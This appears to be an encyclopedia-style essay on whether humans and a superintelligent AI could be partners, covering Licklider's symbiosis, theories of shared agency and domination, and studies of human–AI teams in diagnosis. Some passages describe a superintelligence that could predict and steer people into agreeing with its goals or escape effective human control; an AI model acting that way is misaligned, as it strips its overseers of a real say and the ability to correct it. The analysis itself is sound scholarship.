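# Partnership and symbiosis between humans and superintelligent AI

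## Where the idea of a partnership with machines comes from

Human–machine partnership, or symbiosis, is the idea that people and machines can work together as two different kinds of thinker, each supplying something the other lacks. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave the idea its classic form in 1960, when a computer filled a room and its users planned every step of a calculation in advance. The idea has since grown to include the hope that humans could live alongside AI far more capable than they are, without owning it as a tool or living under its care. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) applies Licklider's term "symbiosis" to whole networks of AI agents and people.

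### Licklider's symbiosis

Licklider (1960) opened *Man-Computer Symbiosis* with a fig tree that only one insect pollinates, a tiny wasp whose larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp cannot eat without the tree. Licklider called this relationship symbiosis, which he defined, quoting Webster's dictionary, as the "living together in intimate association, or even close union, of two dissimilar organisms". In his example both species benefit and depend on each other, but biologists use the word more broadly for any close and lasting association between species, including many in which one is a parasite.

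Licklider argues that people and computers have such different strengths that a person working closely with a computer would think much better than a person alone. He names no benefit to the computer, so his argument is narrower than the comparison with biological symbiosis suggests. In computing, symbiosis has since meant roughly the same thing, close cooperation between human and machine with no claim that the machine benefits.

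Licklider distinguished symbiosis from both artificial intelligence and what J. D. North, of the firm Boulton Paul Aircraft, had called "mechanically extended man". In those older mechanical systems, the human operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion for success, while the machinery extended his reach or sharpened his sight. In artificial intelligence, machines would do the thinking alone. Licklider took that prospect seriously. Herbert Gelernter's program for the IBM 704 already proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students, and made similar mistakes. Licklider was willing to concede that machines would do the thinking in the distant future, so he saw symbiosis as an interim stage.

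Licklider also described a kind of system in which the partnership fails, and this category has probably held up better than his others. The designers of some large control systems had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and left people to do what could not feasibly be automated. Licklider suggested that North might call these systems "humanly extended machines". He did not count them as symbiotic, because the people in them were there more to help than to be helped.

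J. C. R. Licklider's evidence that people needed a machine partner came from studying his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957, having found no time-and-motion study of anyone doing scientific work, he tried a rough one on himself. He soon noticed that he was mainly keeping records, so he recorded less detail than he had planned. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs and other hours telling an assistant how to plot them, though the relations were obvious once the graphs were finished. At one point he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio the same way, so he spent several hours making the data comparable and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted, with some embarrassment,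 that his choice of problems had been strongly influenced by whether the clerical work was feasible.

Licklider observed only himself and said that his sampling was inadequate, so his figure can't be generalized. But his argument requires only the rough proportions. If a machine instantly did all the preparation that took up 85 per cent of his time, he could do a little under seven times as much thinking in the same hours. The gain depends on the machine preparing the work well and on the human's thinking adding enough to justify waiting for it.

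Why expect that? Because, on Licklider's account, the two were built so differently. People are noisy and slow, but they have many channels working in parallel and can change their plans as news comes in. The computers of 1960 were fast and accurate, performed one or a few elementary operations at a time, and stuck to their programs. From these differences he drew a division of labour:

- People would set the goals and supply the motivation ("at least in the early years", he added). They would ask the questions, form the hypotheses, lay down the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with the very improbable situations that no program had provided for.
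- Computers would turn the hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot the graphs, and do the routine work between one decision and the next. They could offer elementary evaluations of a proposed course of action where the statistics allowed it. In diagnosis and in recognising what was relevant they would help where they could, in a clearly secondary role.

He hoped this division would let computers begin to assist with two kinds of thinking. The first was formulating problems, rather than solving ones already formulated, and the second was thinking under time pressure. He asked his readers to imagine directing a battle with the computing service then available. They would spend a day formulating the problem and another with a programmer, then wait until the following week for five minutes of assembly and 47 seconds of calculation. The battle would be long over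 before they received the result, twenty feet of printed numbers suggesting a tactic that needed further study.

The obstacles Licklider listed were practical. Computers were too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so many users would have to share each machine. He pictured "thinking centers" within ten or fifteen years, part library and part computer, joined into a network by wide-band lines. Storing any large part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars. Retrieval would have to work by pattern as well as by name. People communicated with most computers through equipment no better than an electric typewriter, and he wanted a surface on which person and computer could both draw. He also wanted a recogniser for about 2,000 spoken words, and thought five years might be enough to build one.

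Licklider considered language perhaps the most serious obstacle. Computers were usually told each step to take, whereas people are usually given a goal and left to work out the steps. For example, a person can be told to travel from Boston to Los Angeles without being given every turn. Licklider noted early work on programs that could devise their own procedures for reaching a stated goal and called the implications far-reaching, but he did not discuss them further.

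Engineers have since cleared nearly all of these obstacles, though speech recognition took longer than five years. People now give AI systems goals in ordinary language and let them find the steps. Licklider did not list disagreement between the two partners as an obstacle, and had no reason to, since the human supplied the goals and the computer had none of its own.

Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed a similar-sounding programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962). He wanted to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He imagined an architect designing a house on a hillside with a computer "clerk", which redraws the building from any angle and works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The computer was only one of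 his "augmentation means", which covered artifacts, language, methodology and training. Licklider had described a partnership between two dissimilar organisms, whereas Engelbart wanted to improve a trained person together with these aids, and his scheme did not require the computer to become a colleague. He thought raw intelligence was unlikely to be what limited people's effectiveness, so he looked for gains in how they worked, and he expected them to learn new methods of thinking in order to use the machine well.

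### When the machine is better at nearly everything

Licklider assumed that people and computers were each better at something. Computers easily did what people found hard or impossible, and people easily, if not quickly, did much that computers could not do at all. If computers could do everything people can, this division of labour would lose its basis. The two would still differ, but their differences help only if each offers something the other lacks.

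A superintelligence would remove most of that second half. The term means an AI system, or a collective of systems, that far exceeds the best humans and human organisations at nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known definition, as Rafizadeh quotes it in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, compares the machine only with "humans". Including organisations sets a much higher standard. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that the system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that such a system could potentially set its own goals, a job that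 Licklider had given to people.

The words "nearly all" matter here. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economist Noah Smith argues that AI is already superintelligent, although its abilities are "jagged" and people still do some things better. That test may suit his concern, which is who could control the planet, since humans took it from animals despite having worse short-term memory than chimpanzees. But the test is too easy for partnership, because a jagged machine leaves people with work they do better, and Licklider's reasoning still applies.

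Capability asymmetry is the situation in which AI is far more capable than humans at nearly everything. In principle, either limiting AI or making humans more capable could narrow the gap. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written in November 2026 by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow.

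AI systems in late 2026 are not yet superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough; the feats they list include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) presents new measurements that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published in November. The models lagged where the work called for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues, from data on AI use inside OpenAI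 and Google, that the systems manage far shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the AI developer Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, while staff there said that research still advanced mainly with AI as an assistant.

So the work left to people looks much like what Licklider reserved for them, which was judging results and choosing what to work on. It is unclear how reassuring this is. Developers have made their fastest gains with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and so works best where a program can check the answer. Judgment may be fundamentally harder for machines, or it may only have been harder to train so far.

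OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's views and not necessarily the company's, describes what could happen if the remaining gap closed and Licklider's humanly extended machine no longer needed humans. The essay's example is a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than human competitors, even those who use AI. Human involvement only slows the company down, so competition gives its managers and owners a strong reason to give up control.

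Genewein and colleagues consider building that outcome into the definition of superintelligence. Under their "human obsolescence" version, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They decide against this definition, partly because it could mislead. They argue that even if people could add no cognitive work, they would still be needed to use the system for things that humans find useful and worthwhile. This role differs from the one Licklider had in mind, in which humans contributed by being good at part of the thinking.

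### Tool, guardian, partner

When AI is used as a tool, humans alone choose the goals and the AI carries them out. People ordinarily use software this way, and OpenAI wants humans to stay in charge even of superintelligence. The company says it would rather never build such a system than surrender humanity's control over its own future. But it concedes that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose aims agree fully with human interests, may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. People could then keep giving instructions without understanding what they were telling the AI to do.

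In a guardian arrangement, the AI makes decisions for the good of humans, who have no effective power to overrule it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has suggested something close to this. According to Rafizadeh, his proposal is that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI so that it values human well-being as a mother values her child's, even though the child is far less capable. *The Silent Consensus* allows for a similar future, in which machines that held people in high regard would share the wealth they produced. People might live very well, but their welfare would depend on the guardian's goodwill, and they would have no remedy if it failed.

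In a partnership, each side contributes something that matters, both have a say in the goals, and each can refuse, object and hold the other to account. By this standard, the symbiosis Licklider described was at most half a partnership, because both sides contributed but only people chose the goals. A superintelligence would be better than people at nearly everything, so people might have little left to contribute, and it could ignore their say in the goals. It is unclear whether a partnership can exist under those conditions.

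## What makes a relationship a partnership

Partnership has three conditions. Both sides must contribute, have a say in the goals, and have standing, which is the recognised and effective ability to refuse, to contest a decision and to hold the other side to account. None of these conditions requires equality. Aristotle allowed for friendship between people of very unequal rank, and partners in a law firm often hold unequal shares. Still, many good relationships between humans fail at least one of the conditions.

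### Contribution

A person who only receives help is a beneficiary, not a partner. A family fed by a charity isn't its partner in feeding people, even if the charity treats them with respect and asks what they would like to eat. Humans would likewise be beneficiaries if a superintelligence supported them and they contributed nothing to anything it did.

In a partnership, each side's contribution also has to matter: without it, the result would be worse or the two would no longer be doing the same thing. A four-year-old who stirs a bowl that needs no stirring doesn't improve the cake, but she adds a great deal if the point was to spend the afternoon together. So whether humans would contribute to a shared life with superintelligence depends on what that life is for.

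Contributing to the work is the easiest condition of partnership to meet. Even a hammer contributes to building a shelf, though it has no part in deciding to build one.

### Acting together

Two people can also contribute to one result without doing anything together, as strangers do when they keep a crowded pavement moving. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford, tried to say what is missing in a 1992 paper on "shared cooperative activity". Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists the three features that define it:

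- Mutual responsiveness: each adjusts what he does and intends to what the other does and intends.
- Commitment to the joint activity: each has an intention in favour of their doing it together.
- Commitment to mutual support: each will help the other play his part, at least in some circumstances.

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, explains shared intention in terms of ordinary individual intentions. If two people are travelling to Boston together, each intends that they both go, and intends this to happen partly through the other's own intention, which rules out forcing the other into the trunk of the car. Each also intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way. Each keeps the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does, and both openly know all of this. Consistency then requires them to support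 each other. If one traveller intends that both of them get to Boston and knows that the other can't manage the luggage, it would be irrational not to help. The two can have different reasons for going.

*A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) starts from what people acting together may demand of each other. If José is walking to the bank with Marta and suddenly stops, she can ask him to explain himself, rebuke him and tell him to keep walking, whereas a bystander is in no obvious position to do so. Gilbert traces this authority to a joint commitment, which people create by openly expressing their readiness for it. It commits them to endorse a goal "as a body", that is, to act together as nearly as they can like a single holder of that goal. Marta can demand that José keep to the commitment because she helped create it.

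Bratman and Gilbert disagree about whether one person can leave a shared activity without the other's agreement. Suppose José and Marta are walking together and José announces that he is going home. For Gilbert, he needs Marta's agreement, because no party can cancel a joint commitment alone. If he leaves without it, he fails to do something he owed her, even if he has excellent moral reasons to go. Bratman thinks that José can change his mind on his own, and that Marta's intention will then normally lapse too. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, grants that she might be surprised, but distinguishes upsetting an expectation from violating an entitlement. If José promised to come, or led her to rely on him, he does owe her something, but the obligation comes from the promise or the reliance, not from walking together. Bratman's test case is a pair of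 Ayn Rand admirers who sing together after each has told the other "no obligations".

The two disagree less about leaving than this suggests. Gilbert makes an exception for people who understood from the start that either could stop. For example, Patty, who joins Fred on Fifth Avenue and chats as they walk, can leave when she likes. The Rand admirers seem to fall under the same exception, so the dispute is mostly about the default when nobody has said anything. According to *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, the dispute seems to come from clashing intuitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* reports that many philosophers find Gilbert's bar on leaving without the other's agreement too strong, and describes a compromise from Abraham Roth. He would let either party revise the plan alone when circumstances change, and the other would have to go along unless she thought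 the revision was a mistake.

Humans and a superintelligence could agree on the terms of leaving beforehand, so the default terms would matter less than whether both sides kept to the agreed ones. If humans depended on the AI for food and medicine and it could leave at any moment, every disagreement would carry the threat of losing them. If humans could never leave, they would be captives. Partners therefore need a real power to refuse, but the partnership can also require whoever leaves to give notice and reasons.

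### A say over the ends

On Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts, people can act together even when one of them had no say in what they were doing. Blomberg, in *Intentional cooperation*, assumes that people who share a cooperative intention can't physically force each other to carry it out in a particular way, but that rules out very little. Bratman thinks that a master and a slave can share an activity, and that one participant may have coerced the other into it. Gilbert, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that even coerced participants have obligations to each other. Both were explaining what it is to act together, which didn't require a stricter condition. But few people would call the slave his master's partner, so partnership does require one.

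A party has a say over the ends if what it wants can change what the two of them pursue. Being consulted isn't enough if its answers never change anything. Controlling the means isn't enough either, since a good contractor has full control over how the work is done while the client decides what to build.

Philosophers of action have puzzled over how anyone can share a decision in this way. J. David Velleman pointed out that to intend something is to treat the matter as settled, and I can't settle by myself what is partly up to you. Bratman answers that one person can intend a joint activity if he can reasonably predict that the other will play her part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to planning to sunbathe because the forecast is good, and questions whether someone who takes that attitude to another person is really sharing anything with her. The worry is fairly mild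 between humans, because people predict one another badly and Bratman insists that the other person keeps control of her own intentions. A superintelligence might predict people very well, and might also be able to steer them. It could then get humans to agree to every goal it adopted, but their agreement would not make the decision shared. Humans therefore have a say over the ends only if they could have said no and the goal would then have changed.

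### Standing

Even if both sides contribute and the stronger side always listens, the weaker side may have a say only for as long as the stronger side chooses to listen. The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination, whether or not the stronger side ever interferes. In his best-known definition, quoted in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

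Pettit takes his main illustration from Roman thought. In an interview with Persuasion, he describes a slave whose kindly master never interferes and is so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The Romans still considered this slave unfree because he had a master. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, contrasts him with the free citizen, whose independence the law protected regardless of what others wanted. A benevolent superintelligence that nobody could overrule would leave humans in the slave's position, however well they lived. The example also applies with the roles reversed, since the slave is cleverer than his master but lacks standing. People who owned a superintelligence as a tool could easily end up in the position of the gullible master, which is precarious and not a partnership either.

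*Does a Mugger Dominate?* objects that the idea of a capacity to interfere is ambiguous. On one reading it covers far too much, and on the other it means only actual interference, which loses what was distinctive about domination. The broad reading would settle the question of partnership with superintelligence by definition, because any vastly more capable system can interfere with people and so would dominate them merely by existing. It seems better to ask whether anything outside the system's own will would stop it or hold it accountable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination describes dominating power as in some sense unconstrained, and reports general agreement that domination comes in degrees. On this view, a very capable AI could be a partner if the constraints on it were good enough, though whether any would be is an open question.

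Niko Kolodny has challenged the role that Pettit and others give to non-domination in working out what the state should do for its citizens. Even if he is right, this makes little difference to an account of partnership, which needs only the more modest claim that a person who lives at someone's mercy is not that person's partner.

Freedom from domination is only part of standing. Two hermits on opposite sides of a mountain don't dominate each other, but neither has any claim on the other. *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, by the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall, describes what is missing, a kind of reason that depends on one person's authority to make a demand of another. In Darwall's example, a man is standing on a woman's foot. She could point out that moving his foot would reduce the amount of pain in the world, which is a reason for anyone to help. Or she could tell him to get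 off, which is a demand she has the authority to make and he has to answer. He is accountable to her at least for considering the demand, if not for complying with it. Darwall's *Bipolar Obligation* adds that accountability involves standing both to make legitimate demands and to receive them.

Someone can have the power to make demands without the authority, as a mugger does, or the authority without the power, as a political prisoner does. Standing here requires both, so the ability to refuse, contest and hold to account must be recognised as well as effective. This is a stronger requirement than Gilbert's notion of standing, under which Marta would still have the authority to rebuke José even if he could ignore her with impunity.

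### Five hard cases

In each of five familiar relationships the stronger side meets all three conditions. The weaker side clearly does so in only one.

| Relationship | Does the weaker side contribute? | Does it have a say over the ends? | Does it have standing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide dog and owner | Yes | No | No |
| Small child and parent | Yes, if company counts | Very little | No |
| Patient and surgeon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
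| Junior and senior co-author | Yes | Usually | Formally, but not always in practice |
| Constitutional monarch and prime minister | Yes | No | In form only |

The guide dog is the most appealing example of partnership here, but also one of the weakest. Trainers teach these dogs to disobey a command that would take the owner into traffic, so the dog can effectively refuse a dangerous step. But it doesn't refuse the destination, and it can't contest a decision or hold its owner to account. If the owner mistreats it, other humans have to act for it.

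Adults have to act for a small child. The child can say what she wants, and a good parent often gives way, but the parent decides when. Few people object to this guardianship, partly because it is supposed to end with the child able to overrule the parent about her own life. A superintelligence's guardianship of humans need not end that way.

A surgeon's patient knows her symptoms and what she wants her life to be like afterwards, and she decides on that basis whether to have the operation, even though she contributes nothing to the cutting. She can also seek a second opinion, complain or sue. So two parties can be partners despite a great difference in skill. But the patient's standing depends heavily on other surgeons, who can tell her and the court whether the work was any good. Humans dealing with a superintelligence would have no such human experts, and would have to rely on other AI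 systems or on checks that don't require understanding the work.

A junior author can usually argue for a different question or take her name off the paper. If her senior colleague also controls her salary and her references, she may not dare to do either. On Pettit's account, he dominates her to some degree even if he would never consider punishing her. Having another possible employer would improve her standing more than his kindness ever could.

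The British monarch gives the government continuity and legitimacy, and can advise and warn the prime minister in private. The monarch can also legally refuse assent to a law, but none has done so since 1708, and convention now rules it out in all ordinary circumstances. Humans could end up in a similar position with AI, formally approving every important decision after AI has made it.

### Benefit without a say

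Mutualism is a relationship in which both parties do better than they would without each other. People easily confuse it with partnership because they usually hope for both. Sheep on a well-run farm get food, shelter, a vet and protection from wolves, and the farmer gets wool. Both may well gain, but the farmer alone decides which sheep breed and when they die. Domestication offers many similar cases. The bacteria that became mitochondria never agreed to the arrangement, and Licklider's fig tree and wasp both benefit, though neither has a say.

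Partnership can also exist without mutual benefit. Two friends who open a restaurant together and lose their savings were partners throughout.

So evidence that humans would be richer or healthier with superintelligence is not evidence that they would be its partners. Benefits do matter, and a comfortable sheep may be better off than a bankrupt restaurateur. But the sheep's comfort lasts only while keeping sheep suits the farmer, and the sheep can do nothing when it stops. Having a say and standing gives the weaker side some means of keeping the benefits or leaving the relationship.

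### Must the AI have interests of its own?

It is unsettled whether an AI could have interests, in the sense that things could go better or worse for it. It is also an open question whether an AI needs interests to be a partner.

There is a good case that a partner must have something at stake. A party with nothing at stake has no complaint of its own to make, so its refusals and objections would protect no interests of its own. Darwall links the authority to make claims with the idea of a moral agent or person, and a system without interests may be neither. On this view, such a system would be a tool, even if people called it their partner.

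The case against requiring partners to have a personal stake starts with Bratman's and Gilbert's accounts, which require little. Bratman requires participants to have intentions that guide their planning and respond to each other, but he leaves their reasons open. Gilbert holds that people can have a collective goal that none of them personally wants. People can also object on behalf of something other than themselves. A judge, for example, should have no personal interest in a case, but she can still refuse an improper request and demand an explanation for it.

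Groups are another precedent, and a relevant one because a superintelligence could be a collective of systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example from Pettit in which three colleagues will take the train from the airport only if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails on a different count, so each would vote against it. But two of the three find it safe enough, two find it quick enough and two find it scenic enough, so if the group votes on each question separately, it takes a train that every member would have rejected. Pettit concludes that some groups have minds of their own. Critics reply that the members' wish to keep the group consistent may explain the result. If Pettit is right, something can hold aims and act on them without being a creature that feels.

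The second answer seems to fit the three conditions for partnership better. An AI would need aims that it could press and defend, and humans would have to treat its objections as needing an answer. The AI would not need to have a welfare. Without one, it could not be made better off, so the relationship could be a partnership without being a mutualism.

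## When adding a human improves the result

When the result of a task can be scored, researchers can test whether a person's contribution matters by comparing the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Complementarity, which many researchers call synergy, means that the two together do better than either alone. This is a harder test than whether AI helps people. A novice who joins an expert's quiz team will score far better than before, but the team might score lower than the expert would have alone if the novice talks her out of right answers.

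### Combining two estimates

Suppose an AI and a doctor each estimate how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and neither tends to guess too high or too low overall. Call the typical size of their errors (the standard deviation) σa for the AI and σh for the human. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if the doctor's mistakes give no clue to the AI's, and close to 1 if they nearly always go wrong together. A team that gives the doctor's estimate a weight of w, and the AI's the remaining 1 − w, has an error variance (its average squared error) of

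w²σh² + (1 − w)²σa² + 2w(1 − w)ρσaσh

This is smallest when

w = (σa² − ρσaσh) / (σa² + σh² − 2ρσaσh)

With the AI's typical error at one day, the formula gives these results:

| Doctor's typical error (days) | Correlation of errors | Best weight on the doctor | Fall in error variance compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0% |
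| 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.64 | 22% |

If a doctor's errors are independent of the AI's, the doctor can help a lot even when clearly worse than the AI, because their errors partly cancel. If the doctor is ten times worse, the benefit is close to zero but still positive.

The benefit of adding the human falls to zero when ρ, the correlation between the human's errors and the AI's, equals σa/σh, the ratio of the AI's typical error to the human's. This happens at a correlation of 0.67 for the doctor with 1.5-day errors, but at only 0.1 for the doctor with ten-day errors, so a much less accurate doctor needs to be nearly independent of the AI to help. An AI that learned largely from human writing may well share human mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that an AI may provide little independent information, and recommends that teams decide when to collect both judgments before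 the human and the AI communicate.

The negative weight in the last row means that the AI's estimate should be adjusted away from the doctor's. If the AI says 10 days and the doctor says 11, the best estimate is about 9.4. The two usually err in the same direction and the doctor errs by more, so when the doctor's estimate is higher than the AI's, the AI's is probably too high as well. The doctor's estimate improves the result only by helping to correct an error that both have made.

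The team also has to give the human's estimate roughly the right weight. Any weight more than twice the best one makes the team worse than the AI alone. With independent errors, that limit is 0.62 for the better doctor, so a simple average, which gives the doctor a weight of 0.5, still improves on the AI. For the doctor with ten-day errors, the limit is about 0.02, and a simple average would have 25 times the AI's error variance.

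### Knowing when to listen to whom

Giving the doctor's estimate a fixed weight treats it as equally reliable for every patient, but people often know a great deal about a few cases. Suppose one patient in twenty has nobody at home to look after them, which the doctor knows and the AI doesn't. For these patients, the AI is typically off by five days and the doctor by one. For the rest, the AI is typically off by one day and the doctor by ten. If their errors are independent, the best fixed weight on the doctor's estimate is about 0.02, which reduces the average squared error by 2 per cent compared with using the AI alone. Using the doctor's estimate only for the patients with nobody at home, and the AI's for the rest, reduces it by 55 per cent.

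So a partner who is much worse overall can more than halve the error, provided the team can tell when to follow that partner. On average, the team reduces squared error by 24 units each time it rightly follows the doctor and adds 99 each time it wrongly does so, which means one wrong decision to follow the doctor cancels the gain from about four right ones.

This skill matters even more for yes-or-no judgments, because nobody can average "fracture" and "no fracture". Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, cite a theorem that a team generally can't beat both its members if it combines their answers based only on their overall accuracy. They then show that a team that always accepts an answer its members agree on beats both if and only if the human is right in more than half of the disagreements where the team sides with the human,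 and the AI is right in more than half of those where it sides with the AI.

Campagner and colleagues applied this condition to seven clinical studies, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three studies, the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone, and in all three the unaided clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI. For example, endoscopists judging video clips of the bowel were right 77 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent with the AI, which was right 73 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right in 954 cases and wrong in 251.

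In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians using it did worse than the AI alone. Radiologists reading knee scans scored 76 per cent alone and 77 per cent with an AI that scored 80 per cent. They kept their own answer over the AI's 440 times and were wrong in 238 of those cases.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, the radiologists overruled the AI in 87 per cent of disagreements, and clinicians in the other three unsuccessful studies did so in roughly 70 per cent. The clinicians seem to have corrected the AI too often, or at least in the wrong cases. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so the pattern may not hold for real ones.

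### The average over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) is the best-known summary of earlier research. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks that were scored differently, it expresses each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

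The combination did worst on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, losing by 0.27. It gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. With only 34 results, that gain could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, since a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the human and the AI each made the whole decision, and the human then chose between the two answers. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

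Relative ability had a larger effect. When the human was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, including two on which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. People who classified pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which is less than the 73 per cent they would have scored by always accepting its answer.

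Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but the hospital example suggests another reason. The further people fall behind the AI, the less weight their opinion should get, yet a human made the final decision in over 95 per cent of these systems.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI, but stronger and more flexible systems have not made better partners on average. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a successor limited to generative AI, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Humans with AI beat humans alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. The confidence interval for that shortfall, from 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps heavily with the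 earlier one, so teams have not clearly become worse. Without outlying experiments the shortfall is 0.20.

Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the larger collection tested the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether people working with generative AI did better than the AI by itself. The collection also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so it probably has few experiments on the newest models. The human checks on the agents' work were small.

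Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work between humans and AI was associated with better results, a link that had not been statistically significant in their 2024 analysis. They also found that AI performed much better than people on decisions but about as well as them on creative tasks. The earlier advantage of creative work may therefore have come less from creativity than from people still being good at it. They treat these comparisons as exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

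### Doctors and GPT-5

Medicine offers some of the clearest tests, because researchers can write up cases whose diagnoses they know. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 helped clinicians diagnose complex kidney cases. The 97 clinicians, about three-quarters of them kidney specialists and most of them in France, completed 556 case evaluations. The researchers assigned 44 to work without AI. The other 53 gave their own diagnoses first, then saw suggestions that GPT-5 had produced in advance and could revise their answers. Clinicians could list up to three diagnoses for a case, and their answer counted as correct if one of them was right.

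Clinicians without AI were correct in 37.2 per cent of cases and those with AI in 57.5 per cent. GPT-5 alone was correct in 77.1 per cent.

After a wrong suggestion, the clinicians changed only one of 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one. When the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the clinician changed to a correct answer in 85 of 178 cases. In the other 93, the clinician read the correct diagnosis but still left it out of a list with room for three. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports similar stubbornness, with physicians correcting between 35.4 and 47.2 per cent of their initial errors after AI advice.

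Before seeing the suggestions, the group with AI was correct in only 25.4 per cent of cases, well below the group without AI. People may try less hard when they know help is coming, or the gap may be due to chance. Either way, the 20-point difference between the groups is a fairer measure of the benefit than the 32-point improvement within the AI group. The comparison with GPT-5 alone is weaker because it was not part of the randomisation and does not account for the same clinicians answering several cases.

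Other trials have the same order of scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians scored 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. AI alone does not always outperform clinicians working with AI. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes only that clinicians with AI did not "universally" outperform AI alone, and calls the evidence highly uncertain.

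All these written cases leave out much of a doctor's job. Someone has already questioned and examined the patient, decided what was relevant and typed it up, so the AI starts with information it might not have gathered itself. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, included some of this work by having 13 family doctors question simulated patients aloud. An AI that listened in raised the doctors' accuracy from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent, although it could work only with what they thought to ask.

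The benefit is harder to find with real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0 per cent of the rest, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that clinicians with AI did make better decisions. The trial did not test AI without a clinician, so it does not show how much the clinicians added.

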